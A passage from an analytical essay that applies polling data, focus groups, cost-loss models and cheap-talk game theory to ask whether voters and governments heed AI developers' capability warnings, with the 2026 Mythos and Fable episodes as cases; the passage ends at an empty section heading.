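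In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity therefore seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter treats it as a priority. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

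So even a warning that people believed might not change their votes. They do support precautions when pollsters ask about them, though. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This support depends little on fear of extinction. Liberals and conservatives are 17 points apart on that fear in YouGov's figures, but 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The comparison is rough because party and ideology aren't the same thing, but it suggests that many people who aren't worried about extinction want regulation for other reasons, and would want it even if developers had never warned of anything.

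### Executives' warnings against a real incident

Focus groups come closer to a test, because the researcher decides what people hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen.

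In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and writes that the future dangers no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

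The executives' statements did little to change conservatives' beliefs, as would happen in a babbling equilibrium, but an event changed them considerably. Liberals' reaction fits the rise in concern that YouGov found among them.

Focus groups are small and qualitative, however, and these weren't a controlled comparison. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, so it had no reason to isolate the effect of any one change.

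Novelty may also explain part of the difference. The incident was new to most people, while executives' warnings had been in the news for three years. A warning that people have already taken into account won't change their views again, even if they trust the speaker completely.

Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. By Kamada and Siththaranjan's action-based definition, a warning to these participants would be babble even if it frightened them, because it would not change their support for those policies.

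Marx would count the Hugging Face story as publicity too. If it was, it also disrupted OpenAI's training. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards and was still holding back some of its largest runs in August. The story also doesn't depend on OpenAI's word alone, because Hugging Face knows whether somebody broke into its systems.

### Did governments listen?

A government can respond to a warning while most voters pay no attention. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. They wanted the banks to know about the risks and defend their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources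 Say* (2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

In this case a developer's finding changed what officials did, which would not happen in a babbling equilibrium. The response took little effort, since many of the bankers were already in Washington. Officials also had more evidence than a press release. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026) traces both the briefing and the restricted release to Anthropic's internal tests, and notes that the company worked with the federal government to arrange access for vetted firms.

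In June the government went much further. The Trump administration first issued an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models (Brennan Center, 2026). Then, on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

Anthropic was disputing the danger by the time the US put export controls on its latest models, though the controls look like a government finally taking a developer's warnings seriously. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official said the company had been reckless in its response to problems with Fable. Experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the safeguards, which by this account opened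 up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It added that the government's letter gave no specifics.

The order therefore did not follow directly from Anthropic's own findings, because outside firms found the bypass and Anthropic disputed its importance. Anthropic's earlier warnings may have contributed indirectly. A way around the safeguards matters only if there is something dangerous behind them, and Anthropic had said publicly for two months that there was. If the government believed those warnings but not the company's later reassurance, the distinction was reasonable. Anthropic was giving up sales in April, whereas a successful reassurance in June would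 have saved its product.

The government's reasoning is unknown, though. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the administration published neither the order nor its grounds. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. If they were right, the order is not evidence of how officials treat warnings.

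Two later developments make it less likely that a grudge is the whole explanation. The government lifted the controls and approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Before the end of June, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). By August, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) was calling the government's framework for advanced models "voluntary" in name only. A government that examines every leading model before release may take precautions without waiting for the developer's warning.

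### How close is each audience to babbling?

Of these audiences, the US government seems furthest from ignoring developers' warnings, at least when a developer reports test results. Officials acted on the Mythos findings within a day. They took no comparable action as quickly after Amodei's essay or Coxon's resignation, although a forecast about the end of the decade gives them less to act on immediately.

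Security specialists aren't close to ignoring developers' warnings either. They quarrelled over Mythos, but they also tested it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had regarded the announcement as noise. Firefox's developers went on to repair hundreds of flaws. Presumably the model's output persuaded them, so their response is stronger evidence of trust in checkable findings than in Anthropic's word.

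It is harder to tell whether the general public has stopped listening. Liberals seem to discount executives' warnings without ignoring them. Conservatives may be near a babbling equilibrium when executives forecast catastrophe, but the direct evidence is a handful of focus groups. Other conservatives in the same study responded strongly to an account of what one developer's models had done. In both groups, belief affects behaviour less than one might expect. Most people who think extinction is likely don't make AI a priority, and most people support safety rules anyway.

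A survey experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show a real capability warning to a random half of a large sample, telling some that it came from the developer and others that it came from an independent laboratory. They would then ask everyone how likely the danger was and what they would give up to prevent it. If the developer's version changed neither answer and the laboratory's version changed both, people would be ignoring the developer in particular. If neither version had any effect, the cause would be something other than distrust of the developer, perhaps the subject itself.

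## What is lost when a real danger is announced and nobody acts?

The public loses something by ignoring a developer only if listening would have led to better decisions. A public that knew nothing would do far worse than one that knew the truth about every model, but it might do only a little worse than one that listened to the warnings developers actually give.

### The cost of knowing nothing

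Weather forecasters measure the worth of information with the cost-loss model, which is also where the action threshold comes from. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, starts with a user who knows only how often a harmful event happens. Always taking precautions costs C each time, and never taking them costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event and L the unprotected loss. The user picks the cheaper policy. A user with perfect forecasts pays C only when the event is coming, or pC on average. The public under babbling is in the position of the first user, so

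loss from babbling = the smaller of pL and C, minus pC

In the running example, pL is 0.80, which is less than C, and pC is 0.02. The public therefore loses the difference, 0.78, on average for each model tested, whatever the result. Over 1,000 models, it suffers 20 disasters at a total cost of 800, when taking precautions against only those 20 would have cost 20.

In each of the 20 cases where the danger is real, the public loses 40 when acting would have limited the loss to 1, a difference of 39. In the other 980, it loses nothing by not acting. A developer that has just found a real danger will naturally focus on the 39, but the public can't tell which case it is in, so it has to go by the average loss across all 1,000.

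### Poor warnings and audiences that ignore good ones

The public could not have had perfect information in the credibility model, because honest developers give false alarms for 10% of safe AI models and strategic ones warn every time. If the public thinks each kind of developer is equally likely, it should expect a warning with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.55, or about 0.56. Both kinds warn of every real danger, so a public that heeds all warnings suffers no disasters. Its expected loss is about 0.56 per finding, compared with 0.80 if it ignores them.

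Ignoring these warnings therefore accounts for 0.24 of the 0.78 loss. The other 0.54 comes from flaws in the warnings themselves, and even the most attentive audience couldn't recover it without better tests or better evidence of the developer's motives.

| Developer's credibility | Cost of heeding warnings | Cost of ignoring them | Loss due to poor warnings | Further loss from ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
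| 100% | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 22.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |

A single false alarm takes a developer from 50% to 9.1%, and at that level the public is right to ignore its warnings. Heeding them would add 0.12 to the public's losses. But by ignoring them, the public still loses the full 0.78 compared with a public that knew the truth.

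Suppose, though, that this developer is honest and was unlucky with its first model. Its warnings are then as good as those in the top row, so ignoring them loses 0.68 per finding, even though the public may have reasoned perfectly from what it had seen. Urging the public to pay more attention would be bad advice, because most developers with that record are strategic. Only new evidence about this developer would help. At 50% credibility the same advice would be good, because the public already has enough evidence to act on and is failing to use it.

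Habit could produce that second kind of failure. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes its name from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. When someone raises the alarm again, people dismiss it because everyone already considers it foolish.

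In the running example, ignoring warnings can be right at first and become a mistake when danger grows more likely. Suppose the chance of danger was once only 0.1%. Heeding even a perfectly honest developer would then have lost about 0.10 per finding, mostly through false alarms, while doing nothing would have lost 0.04, so the public was right to ignore the warnings. If the chance of danger has since risen to 2%, ignoring the same developer loses 0.68, even though the developer is as honest as before.

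### When the loss is largest

If the probability of danger, p, is below the action threshold, the loss from babbling is p(L − C), which grows as p rises. Above the threshold, the loss is C(1 − p), which shrinks as p rises. The loss is therefore largest at the threshold, p = C/L. With a precaution cost C of 1 and a loss L of 40, the threshold is 2.5% and the loss from babbling is 0.975. Richardson explains in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article about a European weather forecasting system, that always protecting and never protecting have the same expected cost at this point, so knowing the base rate doesn't help the user choose and a forecast helps most.

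Warnings are of little use to the public when the prior probability of danger is far from the threshold for taking precautions. At a prior of 0.1%, the public loses only 0.04 from babbling, because there is seldom anything to warn about. At 90%, it loses only 0.10, because it would take precautions anyway and would seldom regret them. The running example's prior of 2% is close to where this loss is largest, so the example makes warnings look more valuable than they would be in most other cases.

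Raising L increases the loss from babbling until L reaches 50, where the threshold falls to 2% and equals the prior. Beyond that point, the loss stays at 0.98 because the public takes precautions with every model. If L is 100, for example, there are no disasters, but the public unnecessarily restricts 980 safe models out of every 1,000.

With L at 100, then, the public lacks credible reassurance rather than credible warnings, because it already acts as though every warning were true. Bolton and Katok's students did much the same when protection was cheap. This outcome suits the developer with k = 2, which profits from alarm, but it harms the people who could have used the safe models.

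The worse the catastrophe, the less likely a well-informed public is to respond to babbling by doing nothing, which complicates the usual fear that the public will ignore a warning of catastrophe. Doing nothing leads to large losses when the public underestimates the harm. If the public believes that L is 40 when it is actually 400, doing nothing leads to a loss of 8 per finding, while permanent precaution would lead to a loss of 1. About 7 of the loss from doing nothing comes from the wrong estimate of L, and 0.98 comes from not knowing which models are dangerous. A believable warning about one model would deal with that model, but the public would not correct its general policy until it was persuaded about the size of the harm.

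The running example's threshold of 2.5% is within the range of cost-loss ratios that Richardson collects from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Those trades had years of bills to work from, but any such figure for restricting an AI model would be a guess.

### How much exaggeration can a listener put up with?

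A public that can't judge a developer's character can still ask how much more often the developer warns when there is danger than when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the chance of a warning if there is danger to the chance of one if there is none.

A prior of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The threshold of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39. To get from one to the other, a warning has to multiply the odds by 49/39, or about 1.26. In general, warnings are worth heeding if

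chance of a warning in danger ÷ chance of a warning in safety ≥ C(1 − p) ÷ p(L − C)

An honest developer warns about every dangerous model and a tenth of safe ones, so its warnings are 10 times as likely when a model is dangerous as when it is safe. If the public is 50% sure that the developer is honest, that ratio falls to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is still high enough to justify acting on a warning. At 9.1%, it falls to 1.09, which is too low.

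The table shows how the required ratio varies. The last column assumes a developer that never misses a real danger.

| Prior probability of danger | Unprotected loss | Required ratio | Share of safe models it can warn about before the public should stop heeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 1.26 | 80% |
| 2% | 20 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 2% | 10 | 5.4 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 26 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 1.1 | 90% |

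In the running example, a rational public would still barely heed a developer that raised the alarm over four out of five safe models, even though people would ridicule such a developer. When the unprotected loss is large, the public is already close to taking precautions, so weak evidence can persuade it to act. The bottom row shows that this holds even for very unlikely dangers if the loss is large enough.

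But warnings that barely pass the test have little value. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to be right. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. Before the investigation, the judge believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty.

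When this judge convicts, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so acquitting would be just as good. Overall, the judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. A full investigation would have raised that to 100%. Likewise, the public gains nothing from listening to a developer whose ratio is exactly 1.26, but it gains 0.24 at a ratio of 1.8 and 0.68 at a ratio of 10.

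The test can also give people different answers even when they agree about the danger and the developer. A commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, the essay that defends up to 99 false alarms for each wolf, pointed out that two parties are involved. If a wolf comes, the shepherd may lose a hundred times the cost of raising an alarm, while the neighbours lose only ten times the cost of answering one. The twentieth false alarm can then be worth raising but not worth answering. In the running example, a business that depends on a model might face a precaution cost of 5, where the average is 1, so its threshold would be 12.5%. It should heed a developer it fully trusts, whose warnings raise the probability of danger to 17%, but not one it half trusts, whose warnings raise it to 3.6%.

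### When people heed only some warnings

Real audiences usually heed some warnings and ignore others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this partial compliance to the cost-loss model, starting with the fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one, and as many as 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

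If people heed a warning with probability q, the expected cost is qC + (1 − q)pL, where p is now the probability of danger given that warning. With an honest developer in the running example, the average cost per finding is 0.80 − 0.68q, so a public that heeds half of the warnings gets half of the benefit of heeding them all.

The problem gets harder when compliance depends on the forecaster's warning threshold. Roulston and Smith first suppose that every forecast probability is equally common and that compliance equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns only above 60% gets 60% compliance. If precautions cost almost nothing, the ordinary rule is to warn at almost any risk, but then hardly anybody would listen. The best threshold t maximizes t(1 − t²) and is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. Even at the best threshold,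 warnings prevent only about 38% of the losses that a fully compliant public would avoid.

When dangers are rare, Roulston and Smith's fuller results don't support the apparent implication that a doubted developer should speak only when it is nearly certain. Raising the threshold for warning can cut expected costs by more than half when risky forecasts are common and users are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. It cuts them by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant, because people respond only to near-certainties, which almost never come. Warnings about AI probably fall into the second group. Roulston and Smith also admit that how compliance responds to false alarms is poorly understood, and that people may copy their neighbours instead of judging each warning for themselves.

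(Statements about a developer's "false alarm rate" need checking, because the term has two meanings. Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that prove false, which is 83% for the honest developer. Richardson uses it for the share of safe cases that bring a warning, which for the same developer is 10%. A critic and a defender could each quote a correct figure.)

In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) chooses a warning threshold by weighing false alerts, and people's memory of them, against the lead time that an early warning gives. She later used a smoke alarm as the example in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. People switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the fire has spread before anyone moves. A developer that warns at the first hint of a dangerous capability gives everyone longer to prepare, but it will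 also be wrong more often.

### The benefits of not listening

A public that ignores a developer can't be manipulated by it. In the running example, a public that heeds a strategic developer's warnings loses 1 on every model, when it would have lost 0.80 by doing nothing. Being fooled therefore adds a loss of 0.20 per finding. Ignoring an honest developer adds a loss of 0.68, more than three times as much, which is why the credibility threshold is only 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.68), or about 22.7%.

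A listener who judges the developer correctly doesn't need a policy of ignoring it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) restates the standard result that persuasion can't leave a rational receiver worse off on average, because the receiver can always disregard the message. It then proves the same for a receiver that acts on beliefs with the kind of bias the paper models. The result doesn't cover a public that is wrong about what kind of developer it is dealing with. If people put 50% on the honesty of a developer that is in fact strategic, they lose the 0.20 every time. Cai and Wang's laboratory receivers relied on biased messages more than they should have, which suggests that this happens. A blanket rule of ignoring developers would give a credulous audience crude protection against that loss.

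Manipulation may also do more harm than one needless precaution. Suppose the rules that follow an alarm also weaken the developer's rivals, which raises the public's true cost from 1 to 1.5. The threshold for acting then rises to 3.75%. A warning from a half-trusted developer raises the probability of danger only to 3.6%, so the public should now ignore it. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture can therefore defend ignoring a warning without denying that the danger might be real. But this defense works only if the extra cost is substantial, and even a tripled cost wouldn't justify ignoring a warning from a fully trusted developer.

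Distrust might push developers into giving better information. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that it sometimes can, using an example in which a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The firm can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader orders a vague report, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If there is a one-in-three chance that the leader will secretly dictate the message, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest a lot. The leader then orders a fully revealing report to make up for the suspicion, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

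If the bank's independence falls even slightly below two-thirds, no report can bring about the large investment. The leader might as well reveal nothing, and the firm's profit drops back to 1/4.

The benefit of distrust also depends on the firm having a middle option. The leader's vague report hides some bad news that would have led the firm to invest nothing instead of a small amount, and distrust makes the leader reveal it. A yes-or-no warning hides no such news. If the developer with k = 2 could bind itself to a rule, it would choose one under which its silence already proved that a model was safe. Making the public more suspicious could only reduce what it learns from such a developer. Distrust has a better chance of helping where a government can choose among several degrees of restriction.

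Limiting the number of responses may work better than refusing to respond. In *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021) describe a professor who calls both of his graduates great until the hiring committee says it can interview only one. He then admits that one is a bit stronger. They prove that, with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never leaves the receiver worse off if two conditions hold. The limit must still let a receiver who knows the truth act correctly, and the sender must prefer that any given action suit the facts. With three states, the result can fail. Their sender also commits to a rule in advance, which a developer giving cheap-talk warnings doesn't do.

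Bob's situation suggests how a limit might work without such a commitment. Suppose a developer had 100 models and knew the public would restrict only five. With k at 2, it gains 6 from precautions against a dangerous model and 1 from precautions against a safe one, so it would name the dangerous ones first. The public would lose about 0.06 per model, including losses from the rare cases with more than five dangerous models, compared with 0.80 if it ignored every warning. But developers don't release models by the hundred, so the limit would have to cover several years, and the developer would need to be patient enough to save its warnings.

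### If the government already knows

The public's indifference matters less if officials learn about dangers in private, as US officials seem to have done with Claude Mythos. If officials could see every test result and impose the precautions themselves, the loss from public babbling would disappear.

Suppose that officials have a private channel that lets them independently detect and stop 70% of real dangers. The loss from babbling falls from 0.78 to about 0.23. But if officials have taken no action, the chance that a model is dangerous also falls, from 2% to 0.6%. A public warning must then multiply the odds of danger by 4.2 instead of 1.26 to justify action, which requires a developer with about 85% credibility. A better private channel therefore gives the public more reason to ignore developers' warnings, provided the public knows that the channel exists and works. If people merely assume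 that someone in government is checking, they will ignore warnings they should heed.

A private conversation can also be cheap talk. A developer that exaggerates in public may exaggerate to officials too, unless they see the tests or run their own. A receiver's own investigations can also hurt the receiver, because they may change what the sender is willing to reveal. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) identifies when extra information is certain to help the receiver in a two-player game, and shows that it can do harm outside those conditions. Officials who can see a developer's complete results don't have this problem, because the developer has nothing left to withhold. Many precautions also depend on organizations outside government, such as hospitals and small firms that have to repair their own systems, and a secret briefing doesn't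 reach them.

### Late action and permanent harm

The figure of 39 is correct only if a public that ignores a warning can't act later, but often it can still act once the harm begins. Suppose that late precautions cost as much as early ones and save half of the loss. A real danger then costs 21 instead of 40, and ignoring all warnings costs 0.42 per finding. Heeding a developer with 50% credibility costs 0.56, so the public does better to wait until harm appears. With this developer, waiting is better whenever late action would save at least a third of the loss. With a fully trusted developer, late action would have to save about 88% for waiting to be better.

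Whether ignoring a half-trusted developer is a mistake may therefore depend on how fast the harm spreads. If criminals start misusing a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can restrict it within hours. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so late precautions would prevent much less harm.

Organisations also tend to act later than they could have. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, which blew out at a surprisingly high rate. The insurer State Farm noticed the first signs in 1998, but Ford reacted only after some 500 injuries and 150 deaths. Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tyres, so the complaints went to different companies. Acting at that point could still prevent further harm, but not the deaths that had already occurred. A public that plans to wait for signs of harm before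 acting should allow for the time it will take to recognise them.

People who wait for certainty lose benefits even when the forecasts are honest. In Richardson's article on the European forecasts, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acted on a 10% chance of unusual warmth got 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight, while a user with the same ratio who waited for the probability to pass 50% got none.

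The cost-loss model fits irreparable harm poorly because, as Richardson notes, it assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many cases. At 2% per model, a public that never takes precautions is more likely than not to suffer a disaster within 35 models. If society recovers, the average of 0.80 describes its experience well enough. If it doesn't, L has to include everything the disaster would prevent later, and may be far above 50, the level at which the public should restrict every model without waiting for a warning.

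Restrictions are usually easier to reverse than disasters, since a developer can hold back a model today and release it next year. A temporary restriction that cost only 0.5 would be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger was above 1.25%, so the public in the running example should impose it even under babbling. The public would then need credible information to decide when to lift the restriction, and a developer whose warnings nobody believes can't provide it.

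### When nobody knows p or L

The running example treats 2% and 40 as known. For AI, both would be rough estimates, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. Suppose L averages 40 because an unprotected danger has a 90% chance of costing 10 and a 10% chance of costing 310. The public does nothing, as before. If the chance of the worse outcome rises from 10% to 15%, the average loss becomes 55, and the public should restrict every model. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much. Yet the cost of babbling changes only from 0.78 to 0.98, so it is easier to estimate its size than to predict whether it will come from unprotected dangers or needless restrictions.

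Uncertainty about p matters more, because it affects which warnings deserve attention. Paté-Cornell and a student, Paul Fischbeck, reported in 1990 that each flight of NASA's space shuttle had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle and its crew to failure of the heat-resistant tiles. They had found tiles that were poorly glued but still in place. NASA thought the estimate was too high because flights had continued without trouble. A contractor recalculated it from the number of tiles that had come off in flight. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000.

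In the running example, a similar revision would cut the prior from 2% to 0.67%. Warnings would then need to be at least 3.8 times as frequent in danger as in safety, so the public would rightly ignore a developer with 50% credibility, whose warnings are only 1.8 times as frequent. A difference of one lost tile could therefore determine whether the public should heed a warning. Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor had counted the wrong thing, because weak bonds show a danger before anything has failed. Tests of what an AI model can do can also show a danger before a disaster, whereas counting past AI disasters is like counting lost tiles.

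NASA acted on part of the 1990 report. It raised the tile technicians' pay, which reduced turnover, and inspectors used a map of the riskiest tiles. But it didn't develop an effective way to test the bonds without damaging them, and astronauts still had no way to repair the heat shield in orbit. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, after debris had damaged its left wing at launch. The next day NASA, which had lost its copy of the report, asked Paté-Cornell for another. The report didn't predict this exact failure, because she had not examined the carbon panels on the edge of that wing, which the debris seems to have hit first.

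## Do equilibrium refinements rule babbling out?

At k = 6, the developer wants precautions only if its model is dangerous, so truthful warning and babbling are both equilibria. Both sides do worse under babbling, and theorists have tried to rule it out with equilibrium refinements, which are extra conditions meant to exclude equilibria that fit the formal definition but that sensible people wouldn't play.

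Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. Rayco would have to treat plain English as meaningless to ignore Sally's account of her own ability. People normally start with the words' usual meaning, then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

Farrell and Rabin also reject the rule that people will communicate as much as their incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she earns more if Rayco hires her as a manager without learning which one it is. She reveals the task in one equilibrium, but only because Rayco interprets anything she says, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. A good refinement would rule out babbling in the first example but not in this one.

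### Why the standard tests have no force

The best-known refinement for costly signals is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. It applies to messages that nobody sends in the equilibrium being tested. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, describes it in two steps. The first is to find the kinds of sender that could gain from sending an unused message if the receiver gave the response that suited them best. The second is to suppose the receiver knows that only those kinds would send it. The equilibrium fails if one of them would then gain even from the least favourable reasonable response.

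In Cho and Kreps' example, a bully sees what a stranger has for breakfast and decides whether to start a fight. Tough strangers prefer beer, weak ones prefer quiche, and neither wants to fight. In one equilibrium everyone eats quiche, because the bully would fight anyone who drank beer. But a weak stranger already gets his favourite breakfast and avoids a fight, so he can't gain by switching to beer, while a tough one could. The bully should therefore conclude that anyone who drinks beer is tough, and the equilibrium fails.

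This reasoning requires an unused message, and in cheap talk there may not be one. A babbling developer could choose at random among "dangerous", "safe", "no comment" and every other phrase, with the same probabilities whatever its tests showed. Since each phrase would leave the public's belief at 2% and none carries a penalty of its own, the developer would have no reason to avoid any of them. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, notes that every cheap-talk equilibrium has a version in which the sender uses all the messages. The intuitive criterion therefore can't exclude any equilibrium outcome.

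### Taking new words literally

*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) assumes that the two sides share a language and that some statements, called neologisms, always remain unused. The listener understands a neologism's literal meaning, so only its credibility is in doubt.

Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, give the exact definition of a neologism-proof equilibrium. A sender's type is what it privately knows, such as whether its model is dangerous. A neologism is a statement of the form "my type is in group K". It is credible if, were the receiver to believe it, every type in K and no type outside K would be strictly better off than in the equilibrium. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if there is no credible neologism.

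Farrell illustrated the idea with three games. Each has two types of sender, and each pair of numbers in the table gives type 1's payoff first and type 2's second.

| What the receiver believes | "I will tell you" | "I won't tell you" | "I can't tell you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender is type 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| The sender is type 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| It could be either | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

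In "I will tell you", babbling gives both types 2. If the receiver believed the statement "I am type 1", type 1 would get 3 and type 2 would get 0. Only type 1 would gain by making it, so the statement is credible and babbling fails. In "I won't tell you", babbling passes because both types already get their best outcome. The truthful equilibrium fails in that game because both types would gain by refusing to say.

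In the game "I can't tell you", the statement "I am type 1", if believed, would raise type 1's payoff from 0 to 2 and lower type 2's from 2 to 1. Only type 1 would want to make it, so it is credible and babbling fails Farrell's test. But babbling is the game's only equilibrium. If type 1 always identified itself, the receiver would conclude that anyone else was type 2, whose payoff would fall to 0. Type 2 would then do better to pass as type 1 and get 1. So no equilibrium passes the test. Zeng traces the problem to the test's assumption that type 2 will be content with its babbling payoff, which it would lose as soon as type 1 spoke up.

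The same problem arises when danger varies by degree. With a bias of 0.1, babbling leads to precautions of 0.5. If the public believed the statement "the danger is below 0.2", it would take precautions of 0.1, and only developers that saw a danger below 0.2 would prefer that to 0.5, so babbling fails. The equilibrium in which developers say "low" or "high" also fails, because developers that saw a danger above about 0.63 would gain from a new phrase meaning "very high". *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) reports that when this standard game has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes.

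*Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* extends Farrell's test to allow for the possibility that a statement may also lose its credibility if the conversation continues. Under babbling, "the danger is above 0.53" is credible if the conversation ends there. If the public could ask how far above, the developer might credibly add that the danger was near the bottom of the range and get precautions of about 0.55. A developer that saw a danger of 0.52 would prefer those precautions to 0.5, so it would falsely make the original statement too.

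### Farrell's test and the three developers

The test gives a clearer result for a yes-or-no warning. Under babbling, the public puts the chance of danger at 2% and takes no precautions. It would still take none if it believed "this model is safe" or "I can't say". Only "this model is dangerous" could change that, so the result depends on who would gain if the public believed it.

When k is 6, a developer with a dangerous model would gain 2 from making the statement, and one with a safe model would lose 3. The statement is worth making only if it is true, so it is credible and babbling fails the test. Truthful warning passes because a developer with a dangerous model already gets precautions and one with a safe model already avoids them, so neither could gain from a new statement.

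When k is 2, a developer would gain 6 from making the statement if its model were dangerous and 1 if it were safe. It would make the statement in both cases, so the statement isn't credible and doesn't rule babbling out. When k is 9, the developer would lose by making the statement in either case, so it would never make it, and babbling again isn't ruled out.

If the prior were 3%, the public would restrict every model, and the statement that could change its decision would be "this model is safe". At k = 6, a developer with a safe model would gain 3 from being believed and one with a dangerous model would lose 2, so the public could believe the statement and babbling would fail. At k = 9, both developers would gain from being believed, so the public would have no reason to believe either.

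All this assumes the public knows k. Suppose instead that it thinks the developer probably has k = 2 but may have k = 6. "This model is dangerous" is then no longer credible by Farrell's definition, because a developer with k = 2 would also say it about a safe model. The statement that could be credible is "either this model is dangerous or we are a company that profits from alarm". Every developer it describes would gain if the public believed it and acted. The public would act on it if it put the chance of k = 6 at about 20% or more.

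No company would say that, but the public can work out that a plain warning amounts to the same thing. Babbling fails the test if the chance of k = 6 is above 20% and passes if it is lower. That threshold is close to the 22.7% credibility that a developer with imperfect tests needed earlier. A developer whose credibility has fallen to 9.1% after a false alarm is well below both figures, so Farrell's test gives the public no reason to start listening to it.

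### Do people behave as the test predicts?

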